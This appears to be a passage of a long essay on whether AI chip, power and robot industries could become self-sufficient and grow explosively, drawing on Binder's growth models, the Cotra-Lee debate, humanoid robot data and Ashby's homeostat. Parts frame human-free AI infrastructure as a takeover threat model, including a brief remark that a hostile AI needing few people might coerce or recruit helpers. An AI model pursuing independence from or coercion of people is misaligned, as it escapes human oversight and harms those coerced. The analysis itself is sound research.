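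Robots and data centres make up only about 2 per cent of output in the fastest-growing mix. In Binder's results with round-the-clock shifts, a tenfold rise in their cost cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. He understates this effect when he writes in the essay that even a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly. The economy would still grow very fast by historical standards.

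Tables for other rich countries give similar doubling times, from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from something peculiar to American industry. It doesn't address a weakness of all such tables, which combine thousands of products into each sector and measure them in money. A dollar of common chips looks the same as a dollar of the rarest kind, so the tables would not show a part that nobody could make quickly, like the missing bearing in the last section.

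Today's economy also lacks the mix of industries that would grow fastest. To reach it, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of American output to 17 per cent, and construction from under 5 per cent to almost 20. Binder therefore expects growth to start slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again.

### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

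A factory that takes two years to build is a modest burden in an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year. If the economy doubles every ten or eleven months, it grows almost fivefold in that time, while the steel and concrete in the unfinished factory produce nothing. Binder describes this with a simple model in which new equipment starts work after a delay of L years. If r is the growth rate without any delay, the actual rate g satisfies

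g = r × e<sup>−gL</sup>.

With a one-year delay, an industry that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1 per year grows at 0.57, and one that would otherwise grow at 2 grows at 0.85. Doubling the productivity of the equipment therefore raises the growth rate by only about 50%.

The length of the delays is partly a guess. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months, and he halves this to get the average delay because the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. If the average delay for buildings were instead two years, the growth rate with round-the-clock shifts would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no delay for other equipment.

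In the third part of the series, Binder redesigns production for an economy without workers. Such an economy would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and it could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. It could also return to older methods that use less equipment. The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers saved labour by using more equipment per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery might therefore expand faster than a 2017 mill with five workers, if robots did the work cheaply. Binder estimates that these changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

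He is confident about the offices but much less sure how flimsy machines could be, and he could match only 97 of the 398 sectors with older data. Still, the result somewhat supports Ellery's preference for simple machines, which might help an industry grow faster as well as make more of its own parts.

### Metals, fuel and energy

Fast growth would force miners to use poorer ores. The average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the size of the economy would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would then take 1.4 times as much equipment as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times the size. In ores with only around 0.1 per cent copper, the copper stops forming separate mineral grains, and the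 energy needed to extract it might jump by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Binder answers that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. In his model, scarcer metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. This is a good reply for the first few doublings, but his estimates stop at ten times today's economy, which an industry that doubled every year would reach in less than three and a half years.

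Oil would run short sooner. About 1.5 trillion barrels are still recoverable, and Binder calculates that duplicating the world's buildings and equipment would take 0.7 to 1 trillion, so the remaining oil could support roughly one doubling. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also models an all-electric economy. At the costs projected for 2030, it would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power and 1.5 years on solar power with four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is optimistic because four hours of storage will not last through a night.

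New power plants also take energy to build. The *energy payback time* of a solar panel is how long it must run to produce as much energy as went into making it. Suppose panels and their batteries together have an energy payback time of one year. If all their output went into making more panels and batteries, the energy supply could double in about eight months at best. If two-thirds of the energy went to the rest of industry, doubling would take just over two years.

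Binder does not give payback times, but his calculation includes the effect indirectly because the tables count the electricity used to make equipment. But he treats solar modules as ordinary electronics, so he may underestimate the electricity needed to refine their silicon.

### Rules against it

A government could forbid automated factories even if the metals and energy were available. Binder agrees that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it would prevent growth, because a country that banned the factories would fall behind one that allowed them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, also concludes that restraining growth would generally require lasting global coordination, which might be infeasible. Neither argument shows that fast growth is inevitable. The von Neumann rate is a maximum that an economy reaches only if those who control its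 output choose to put all of it into more machinery.

### Tasks that still need people

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. He expects that someone would probably have automated that task too by then.

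The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti predict much slower growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They model an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. Their results depend on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3.

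They calculate that if machines did 95 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities, output would rise by a factor of 20<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, or about 3.6. This is lower than Binder's 20 partly because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. If all the displaced workers moved into those tasks and did them equally well, output would rise at least 20-fold, even with σ at zero. The disagreement is therefore partly about how easily workers can switch tasks. An accountant cannot quickly learn to adjust a chip-making machine, especially if much of the skill is tacit.

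The larger disagreement is about when automation will come. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business, Jones and Tonetti's model has the economy growing by 2.5 per cent a year in 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows how much the forecast depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

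These forecasts depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industry had automated in each period, and used the answers to estimate that machines across American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

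Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports a fastest scenario of 13 per cent growth by 2040 from the same research, and argues that even this is too low. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, because general-purpose robots should match a typical worker by around 2030, after which energy would limit growth more than labour. But this forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones, and the post offers little evidence for that.

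Jones and Tonetti also measure something different from Binder. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, playing professional sport, and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. These matter for national income, but a foundry can expand without them. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to what an industry needs to maintain itself. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds choosing which hypothesis to test, which a self-sufficient industry would have to do whenever it redesigned a part.

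Binder replaces the workers in the 2017 economy with robots and computers, so his growth rate depends on the assumption that labour is already automated. His tables therefore cannot show whether machines will learn to do these tasks. He acknowledges that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, but calls that "a claim about technology rather than economics". Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview to an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

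## How far is today's industry from running without people?

Today's economy is far from the fully automated one that Binder models. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector would still cut its output to zero. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but without workers the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle.

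Cotra defines *adequacy* as the point at which machines could first produce anything in a sector without people, however slowly. At *parity*, a sector would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people. At *supremacy*, it would produce more without people, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse. For the industries that make and power AI chips, adequacy is roughly the same as self-sufficiency. High productivity is poor evidence of adequacy, since a tractor multiplies a farmer's output but produces nothing without a farmer.

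### From quartz mine to power station

The supply chain for AI chips runs through Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Its quartz is pure enough to make the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Rewind Asheville cites an estimate by the writer Vince Beiser that 70 to 90 per cent of the crucibles used for chip silicon worldwide are made from this quartz. Sibelco, one of two companies that mine there, has two orebodies, two plants that process the mineral and two that purify it chemically.

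Machines dig, crush and purify the quartz, and people run and repair the machines. This may not take many people. When The Quartz Corp closed one of its Spruce Pine plants indefinitely, it cut only 20 to 30 jobs, although it may have kept some of the plant's workers on elsewhere.

Wafer makers melt silicon in the crucibles, slowly pull it out as a single crystal and saw it into thin discs. Computers can control the temperature and the speed of the pull, but people still look after the furnaces and saws.

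The wafers then go to a fabrication plant, where machines build up the circuits layer by layer. The largest operator of such plants for AI chips is the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose plants could process more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. It has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. That is a capacity of about 190 wafers a year for each employee, including those who never enter a plant. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work in the plants, and that people remain mainly because someone has to know how to fix equipment when it breaks. TSMC's chairman does not expect to need fewer people soon and, according to Focus Taiwan, worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave the industry short of engineers and technicians.

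In a data centre, software assigns jobs to chips, while technicians install servers and replace failed parts. Data centres and chip plants also need a great deal of power, and TSMC alone uses nearly 10 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. Power stations and grids run largely under automatic control, but people inspect and repair them. The Chinese utility State Grid announced in April 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations. SigmaLive's *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation, cites state media's estimate that each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour. The savings could be that large only if people still do much of this work.

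### How long would it run unattended?

Servers can last for years without anyone touching them. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of servers off the Orkney Islands. When it raised the container two years later, the servers had failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. One suspected reason was that nobody had been there to bump into them. Even at a much higher failure rate, with 5 per cent of the working servers in a data centre failing each year and nobody replacing them, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years.

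But Microsoft's container received its electricity by cable from the shore. Nobody has left a national grid alone to find out how long it would last, and neither Cotra nor Lee offers an estimate. Automatic controls can balance supply and demand from second to second and disconnect a damaged line, but they cannot repair it. Without people, a grid would lose more lines in each storm, and many power stations would run out of fuel once deliveries stopped. The grid would probably fail long before most of the servers wore out.

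Spruce Pine, North Carolina, suggests how a nearly undamaged mine can still depend on people outside it. Both quartz companies there shut down when Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024. Sibelco's mine suffered only minor damage, but Bloomberg's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* (2024) reports that restoring power was still crucial. The mine needed dozens of people from another company before it could run. Hunterbrook's *WE’VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE* describes line crews who had found trees on every line, and quotes a lineman who had "no earthly idea" when the substation would be working. When Sibelco restarted production, it thanked its employees for their resilience and teamwork.

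### Factories with the lights off

A *lights-out* factory can make its products with nobody on site. The best-known example is run by the Japanese company FANUC, where robots have built other robots this way since 2001. According to a 2003 account, they built about 50 robots a day and could run for up to 30 days without supervision. The factory still receives parts and materials from outside, so the robots do not reproduce in von Neumann's stronger sense.

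Lights-out production has spread since then. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, has a plant near Beijing with eleven automated lines that can make 10 million phones a year. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips, has 56 lights-out factories. But few factories run this way all the time. A few machine shops run their machines unattended at night and at weekends, but they still need someone to remove the finished parts and set up the next job. At a Philips plant in the Netherlands that used 128 robots to make electric razors, nine people checked the results.

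The automation percentages that companies publish can mislead. Xiaomi has said that machines do 91 per cent of the assembly at its car plant in Beijing, where more than 700 robots weld, rivet and glue the bodies. That figure covers assembly and leaves out the human work that goes into repairing the robots or supplying them with parts.

### What humanoid robots can do

Many of the remaining jobs are in places built for human bodies, such as stairwells and substations. Manufacturers hope humanoid robots can take over these jobs without anyone rebuilding the surroundings. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September its count had passed 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

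Other counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Some of the difference may come from how each count defines a humanoid. Counterpoint, for example, includes the maker Galbot, whose pharmacy robot has a head and arms but moves on wheels.

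Most of these robots do not work in industry. According to Counterpoint, more than 60 per cent of them in the first half went to entertainment, research and producing training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, or about 4,000 robots across the two sectors. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

Humanoid robots vary widely in price. DIGITIMES reports that the Chinese company Unitree launched its small R1 humanoid at $5,900 in July 2025, a price that appealed mainly to schools and researchers. The full-size Kuavo, from Leju Robotics, sold for an average of about $46,000 that year, 26 per cent less than the year before. Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a humanoid to fall by another 15 per cent in 2026.

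Humanoid robots are slower than people at factory work. UBTech, a Chinese company that sells humanoids to factories, told the Financial Times in January that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). It hoped to reach 80 per cent by 2027. At the company's training centre in Liuzhou, China, a staff member told Reuters that the robots managed simple tasks at 20 per cent of a human's speed or output, but might catch up in two to three years. BMW is testing a humanoid in South Carolina that moves car parts from containers to trolleys, and one of its executives also admits that the robots are slower than people.

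The robot in Binder's model costs $30,000 and does the work of four employees. That price is already realistic, but that output is not. A robot that is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human would do the work of only one or two people even if it ran day and night, and only in the few jobs it could do.

Factories may not need humanoids for most of this work. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Low demand for humanoids in car plants is therefore weak evidence that automation has stalled. It is stronger evidence of competition from cheaper machines, which usually need a person nearby.

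### Twenty-one technologies

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, a preprint from the University of Tokyo, tries to list everything an AI would need to survive in the physical world without people. The list has 21 technologies in five domains:

- maintaining and copying hardware, which includes self-repair, spare parts and self-replication
- managing energy and materials
- recognising and sensing the surroundings
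- learning and adapting
- communicating and cooperating, which includes ethical judgement

Yamakawa compiled the list with help from ChatGPT, then asked versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve. A rating of 1 meant a few months to several years, and a 5 meant possibly more than a century. The chatbots gave separate ratings for AI with human help on site, with remote human help, working unaided on Earth, and working unaided in space.

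In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human help decreased. Self-replication, acquiring resources and ethics were rated the hardest. Yamakawa concludes that full independence would probably take more than a century with current technology, though human help could shorten this considerably.

The fifth run, the second of two with Gemini, reversed the order, making independence easiest in space with nobody around. Yamakawa suggests reasons this might be true, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulation. It seems more likely that the ratings are unreliable, and Yamakawa also warns against trusting them too much. Developers had already used one of the 21 technologies, self-supervised learning, to train the chatbots. A mine could run without ethical judgement, though it matters a great deal for how AI treats people.

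The preprint is more useful for its reasoning about hardware and software. Yamakawa expects that research on learning will speed up as computers improve, because it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments, while self-replication requires whole chip factories. The need for chip factories was also an obstacle for the NASA team and Ellery when they tried to design a factory that could copy itself.

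### Ten years or fifty?

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how soon a self-sufficient AI population could exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

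They disagree less about how quickly factories could make robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026. If that number doubled every year, annual shipments would reach 100 million in eleven years, near the fast end of Lee's range. But Lee thinks no existing robot is good enough to be the prototype, so the 10 to 20 years haven't begun. Cotra thinks existing bodies might be able to do much more with better software.

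### Hands or brains

Lee first doubts that robots can match the human hand, which has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors needed to collect data about touch. She also gave a common reply, that other sensors might make up for this, as radar and lidar do for the limits of cameras in driverless cars.

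Several Chinese executives and researchers who spoke to Reuters agree with Cotra that intelligence is the larger problem. An experiment by the American company Figure also supports her view. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 per cent of their trials at household tasks, such as folding towels, in 30 homes they had never seen. A version of the software trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9 per cent. The improvement came from better training, so the robots' bodies were already capable of much more than the weaker software achieved.

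Machine parts, however, have to be handled more precisely than towels. UBTech's factory robot needs a person to change its hand when it changes tasks. Galbot says its pharmacy robots succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, and that most failures come from trouble gripping an item, not from choosing the wrong one. In Tide News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), the engineer Tan Dapeng gives the example of tightening a screw. The threads have to line up, and when a nut is slightly out of specification, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand.

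Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had fitted existing machines with larger knobs. Larger knobs would help robots operate machines more than repair them, since a robot's joints contain many small parts.

### Robots repairing robots

Lee's second doubt is about upkeep. A human body can work for decades, but a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. In a self-sufficient industry, other robots would have to do that repair, so their slowness would delay repairs as well as production.

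Suppose a robot works for 168 hours between breakdowns and a person would need 40 hours to repair it. Robots as fast as people would spend 24 per cent of their time repairing one another. At 30 per cent of human speed, each repair would take 133 hours, leaving about a fifth of the robots' time for other work. At 20 per cent, each repair would take 200 hours, which is longer than a robot works between breakdowns, so the robots could not keep up with their own repairs however many of them there were. A production system shrinks for the same reason when its eigenvalue is above 1.

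Real robots may be much more durable than this, but sales figures don't show how long they last. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company calls long-term maintenance a separate challenge from prototyping or mass production. Tide News reports that when its reporter visited a car plant known for its humanoids, the robots had all gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Of Lee's objections, this one has the least public evidence on either side, and reliable figures for breakdowns and repair times would help a lot to settle it.

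### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the arrangement. He says that Waymo's software could handle 99 per cent of driving situations about ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. Fortune (2026) describes a small example from Beijing, where customers can hire a robot that sorts shoes and folds clothes and comes with a human cleaner.

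Automating 99 per cent of the work need not reduce the number of workers, because industry would employ as many people as before if it also grew a hundredfold. Binder makes a similar argument for fast growth, that people freed from most tasks could concentrate on the few that remained. Binder could therefore be right about growth and Lee about self-sufficiency, since an economy might become many times larger and still stop without its last few repair workers.

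Cotra thinks specialised machines could do much of the remaining work and general-purpose robots could do the rest. She also suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee doubts this because the helpers would have to be wherever something might go wrong. The quartz mine at Spruce Pine partly supports both views. One plant may need only a few dozen workers, but Spruce Pine also needed line crews, and other mines have their own crews.

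### What chip workers know

The semiconductor industry is Lee's main example of tacit knowledge. Cotra gives two ways AI could acquire it. Companies could train AI systems on the tasks that workers in Taiwan do, because automating those tasks would be profitable. Or AI could become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

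Lee questions how much owners would profit from removing workers. If a plant would not run much faster without them, the owner would save only their wages. TSMC's 90,000 employees cost roughly $12 billion a year, at an average of about $136,000 each in pay and benefits. That is already a large incentive to automate, but Cotra thinks the chance to expand is a larger one, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. TSMC's chairman fears a shortage of engineers, which supports her view. Lee replies that the difficulty of passing on expertise may be keeping America from building more plants. If he is right, automating that expertise would be especially valuable, but also especially hard.

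TSMC has a plant in Arizona, so people can transfer its know-how to a new site. Whether machines can learn it depends partly on what people record. Experienced workers at chemical plants, for example, can tell what is wrong with a machine from its sound or vibration, according to Tide News. A microphone can record the sound, but an AI would also need to know what the worker did about the fault and whether that worked. Some faults are so rare that there would be few examples.

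Trial and error could fill such gaps in tacit knowledge, given enough time and spare material. Companies that automate gradually can spoil some wafers while experts are still there to help. An industry that had just lost its people would have to learn before its chips and spare parts ran out, so tacit knowledge is a much bigger obstacle to surviving people's sudden disappearance than to automating gradually.

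### One robot for every job

Collier asked Cotra who would bother to automate production of the thousands of obscure products used to make chips. Cotra answered that nobody would need to automate them one at a time. She compared robotics with software, where specialised programs first mastered arithmetic and chess, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. She expects robots trained on a wide enough range of physical tasks to handle new ones in the same way.

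This disagreement matters most because a robot that could learn any physical job would also solve much of the last one per cent and the problem of tacit knowledge. Figure's results show that some learned skills carry over to unfamiliar homes. But Reuters reports that a robot trained on a task at one workstation may fail when the lighting, angle or equipment changes. Errors also add up over a long job. If a robot succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish a 20-step repair only 36 per cent of the time.

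More data might help. The analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that the industry has about 500,000 hours of good training data and needs 100 million, a gap that "neither capital nor volume can close quickly". But 50,000 robots, about as many as Counterpoint expects in 2026, would produce 100 million hours in a year if each recorded 2,000 useful hours. The difficulty is making the hours useful. At Liuzhou, where people wearing headsets guide the robots, even an experienced trainer gets only one usable movement from 50 attempts. At that rate the same 50,000 robots would need about 50 years. Methods that learn from recordings of people, or from failed attempts, could shorten this a great deal.

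Cotra also thinks that very intelligent AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but he compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, yet nobody knows how to build one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thinks that matching the human body might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

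Lee's forecast fits the robots of 2026 better, since they are slow, need people to look after them and mostly don't work in factories. Cotra's depends on how fast the robots' software improves, and results like Figure's make it hard to rule out a large change within ten years. Both would watch the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands, and Lee would also watch cost and ease of repair. He says a rapid increase in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. The increase has begun, but subsidies and state purchases account for much of it. Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026. Repeat orders from unsubsidized factories would be stronger evidence against his forecast.

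### How many people does AI still need?

Cotra wants someone to measure how many people the world's AI systems need to keep running. She guesses that today's AI population requires tens of millions, and Lee did not object to the figure. She would track the number as it fell. A hostile AI that needed a million people would have to keep a whole society working for it, but one that needed only hundreds or thousands might find enough people to coerce or enough who were willing to help.

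An input-output table can give a first estimate of how many workers AI depends on. Suppose that in the first example, where industry makes only machines and energy, it takes three workers to make a machine and two to make a unit of energy. If AI uses 10 units of energy, producing those units takes 20 workers. But the industry must also make about 5 machines to replace those it wears out, and about 4 more units of energy for its own use, which brings the total to 44 workers. Official statistics record how many people work in each sector, so a rough version of this calculation for AI should be possible with tables like Binder's.

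Cotra describes the mapping as a project someone could do, but doesn't explain why nobody has done it. One likely reason is that, as Collier argued in the debate, the chips and power behind AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. For example, TSMC's 90,000 employees also make chips for phones and cars. The tables are also too coarse, because they would group the Spruce Pine quartz workers with people who mine much more ordinary minerals.

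An employment count would also wrongly include people whose work AI systems don't need, and leave out the farmers and builders who feed and house the necessary workers. The number of people needed also depends on the length of time. A data centre might need nobody for a single night, but over a month it would need people to keep the power on, and over ten years it would need the chip plants, the quartz mine and everyone who supplies them. Cotra's figure of tens of millions can only be a guess until someone fixes that period and decides whose work to count.

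## How can a system turn failures into further organisation?

Much of the work that people still do in automated industry is dealing with things that go wrong. A line crew that clears a fallen tree from a cable restores the line to its earlier condition. A technician who finds out why a pump keeps leaking may go further and change the seals on every pump of that type, which leaves the plant less likely to fail than it was before the leak. An industry without people would have to make repairs like the crew's to survive, and improvements like the technician's to cope with problems that its designers never foresaw.

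### Backups and repairs

A backup keeps a system running after a part fails, but only until the backup fails too. Robertson and Bond (2025), in *Technological and Biological Systems’ Resilience*, give the example of the Voyager spacecraft, which have no workshop, technician or stock of parts. They conclude that backups and stockpiles only extend a system's life unless they keep it running long enough to be repaired.

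Suppose a plant needs one working pump and runs two, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year. If nobody repairs them, the chance that both will have failed after ten years is about 42 per cent. If a replacement always arrives within a week, the chance that both will be out of action at the same time during those ten years is about 0.4 per cent.

According to Robertson and Bond, a repair requires materials, knowledge, and something that can notice the fault and act on it. A living cell has all of these nearby, since blood brings the materials and the cell's DNA contains the plan for the whole body. Replacing a machine component may require a factory on another continent. Automatic systems commonly detect their own faults or route messages around a broken part of a network, but people still usually replace the part that failed.

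Even perfect repair only restores the system to how it was before the failure. After ten years of prompt replacements, each pump still has a 10 per cent chance of failing in the next year.

### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that reorganised itself when it failed. The *homeostat*, which he describes in *Design for a Brain* (1952), has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet changes the electric currents that move the other three. With some wiring settings, the magnets settle in the centre and return there when pushed, but with others they swing away faster and faster.

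If a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit moves to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. If the magnet is still out of bounds two or three seconds later, the switch moves again. Once the magnets return to the centre, the switching stops and the machine keeps its new wiring. The four switches together allow 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations.

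Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. He explained it with an autopilot connected backwards to an aircraft's controls. When the aircraft rolls slightly, an ordinary autopilot wired this way makes the roll worse until the aircraft crashes. An ultrastable autopilot also makes the roll worse at first, but when the roll passes a limit, it changes its own connections until it reaches a setting that levels the aircraft. When Ashby reversed a connection in a one-unit version of the homeostat, the first new setting happened to work, but when he reversed it again, the machine needed four attempts.

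The homeostat does all this without any model of what went wrong. *Mortal Computation* (2023) classes it as blind variation with selective retention, because the parts that select have no information about the process they control. *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), a commentary on Ashby's work, attributes the machine's new behaviour entirely to the random switching, not to any inner drive towards order. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a system to handle unanticipated faults. Ashby calculated that a simple system with 1,000 variables would need at least 1,000 correct adjustments to be stable, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one would need to specify only about six things.

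The new wiring suits the conditions in which the machine found it, but is not necessarily better in general. In one test, Ashby joined two magnets with a thin glass fibre so they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and it switched settings until it found one that worked. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new setting depended on it. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes ultrastability as a slow second loop that changes a system's structure only after a failure and keeps the new structure even after the disturbance ends. Similarly, a factory that redesigns its products around a shortage may depend on the substitute long after the shortage is over.

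Di Paolo (2006), in a set of lecture slides, argues that an ultrastable system can be said to have learned, because it can reorganise itself to withstand a kind of disturbance that used to upset it. This learning is very limited, since a homeostat that adapts to one situation and then to another loses the first adaptation and has to search again from the beginning when the first situation returns. Ashby found a partial exception when he kept alternating between two situations and the machine eventually settled on a setting that worked in both.

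Ashby also acknowledged that the method can fail. It is useless against a sudden lethal event, because the machine takes no action until it has passed a limit. The pause between attempts must be long enough for a good setting to show results, but short enough to limit the damage from a bad one. The limits must also be in the right places. Ashby compared a machine with badly placed limits to a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother more than once smelt burning and found her leaning against a hot stove.

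The search is also not guaranteed to end. Ashby later wrote that all isolated systems of a very broad class move towards equilibrium, but the biographical page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls this an overstatement because some systems wander indefinitely. Random rewiring saves a system only if a workable setting exists and the system finds it in time.

### Learning from accidents

Airlines avoid much of this blind searching by finding out why each failure happened. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal gave way. The test showed that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin. Manufacturers could use that knowledge in aircraft that had never crashed, whereas the homeostat passes on nothing to other homeostats.

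Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold improvement. Accident investigation doesn't explain all of this, since engines, navigation and pilot training also improved for other reasons. But such a long decline in the death rate would be hard to explain if airlines had only replaced the aircraft they lost.

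Safer flying also leaves investigators with fewer accidents to study, so since 1976 NASA has run a system that lets American flight crews report mistakes and near misses in confidence. If someone reports it, a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a crash, with little or no harm.

Investigations can also lead organisations to change the wrong thing. *Repair in Socio-technical Systems* (Colmellere, 2015) studies a breakdown in a workshop with 54 employees at a pharmaceutical plant. In April 2004 a sensitive nozzle stopped holding its vacuum, and production halted for three weeks while a team of managers and engineers tried one wrong diagnosis after another. They then called in the technician who knew the device best. He traced the fault to a small change that a colleague had made to improve the device's performance, and the repair took a few hours.

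The managers blamed the colleague and used the breakdown to reorganise the workshop. They added a maintenance engineer to its management and tried to restore their authority over the operators, but they hired no more maintenance technicians and kept the same arrangements with subcontractors. The equipment problems and the conflicts continued. Colmellere concludes that the reorganisation was based on an incomplete diagnosis. For years the operators had put off small repairs, ignored failing sensors and disconnected faulty equipment from the control system, which left the workshop less able to detect faults.

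### Causing failures on purpose

Some firms cause failures deliberately to find weaknesses. Around 2010 the streaming company Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down the company's servers at random while customers were using them. This would soon expose any service that needed every server to work, so engineers had a strong reason to design services that could keep running after losing one.

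This grew into a method called *chaos engineering*. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos start each second. They predict that this measure will stay steady if a particular part fails, then make that part fail for a small share of users and check the prediction. If the service gets worse, they stop the test and correct the weakness.

Netflix ran Chaos Monkey, a program that selected servers and shut them down, during working hours so that engineers could deal with the consequences. People still had to work out why a shutdown had caused problems and how to change the system. This kind of testing is also much less disruptive for software than for heavy industry, because a server restarts in minutes, whereas a blast furnace that goes cold with iron inside may take weeks to recover.

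### Selection through failure

Selection can improve a system even if nobody learns why anything failed. When an inefficient foundry goes bankrupt, other foundries can hire its workers, buy its furnaces and take over its customers. The average foundry is then more efficient, even if no individual foundry has improved. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction.

Replacement can account for much of a system's improvement. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from new shops replacing much less productive ones, and hardly any from existing shops improving.

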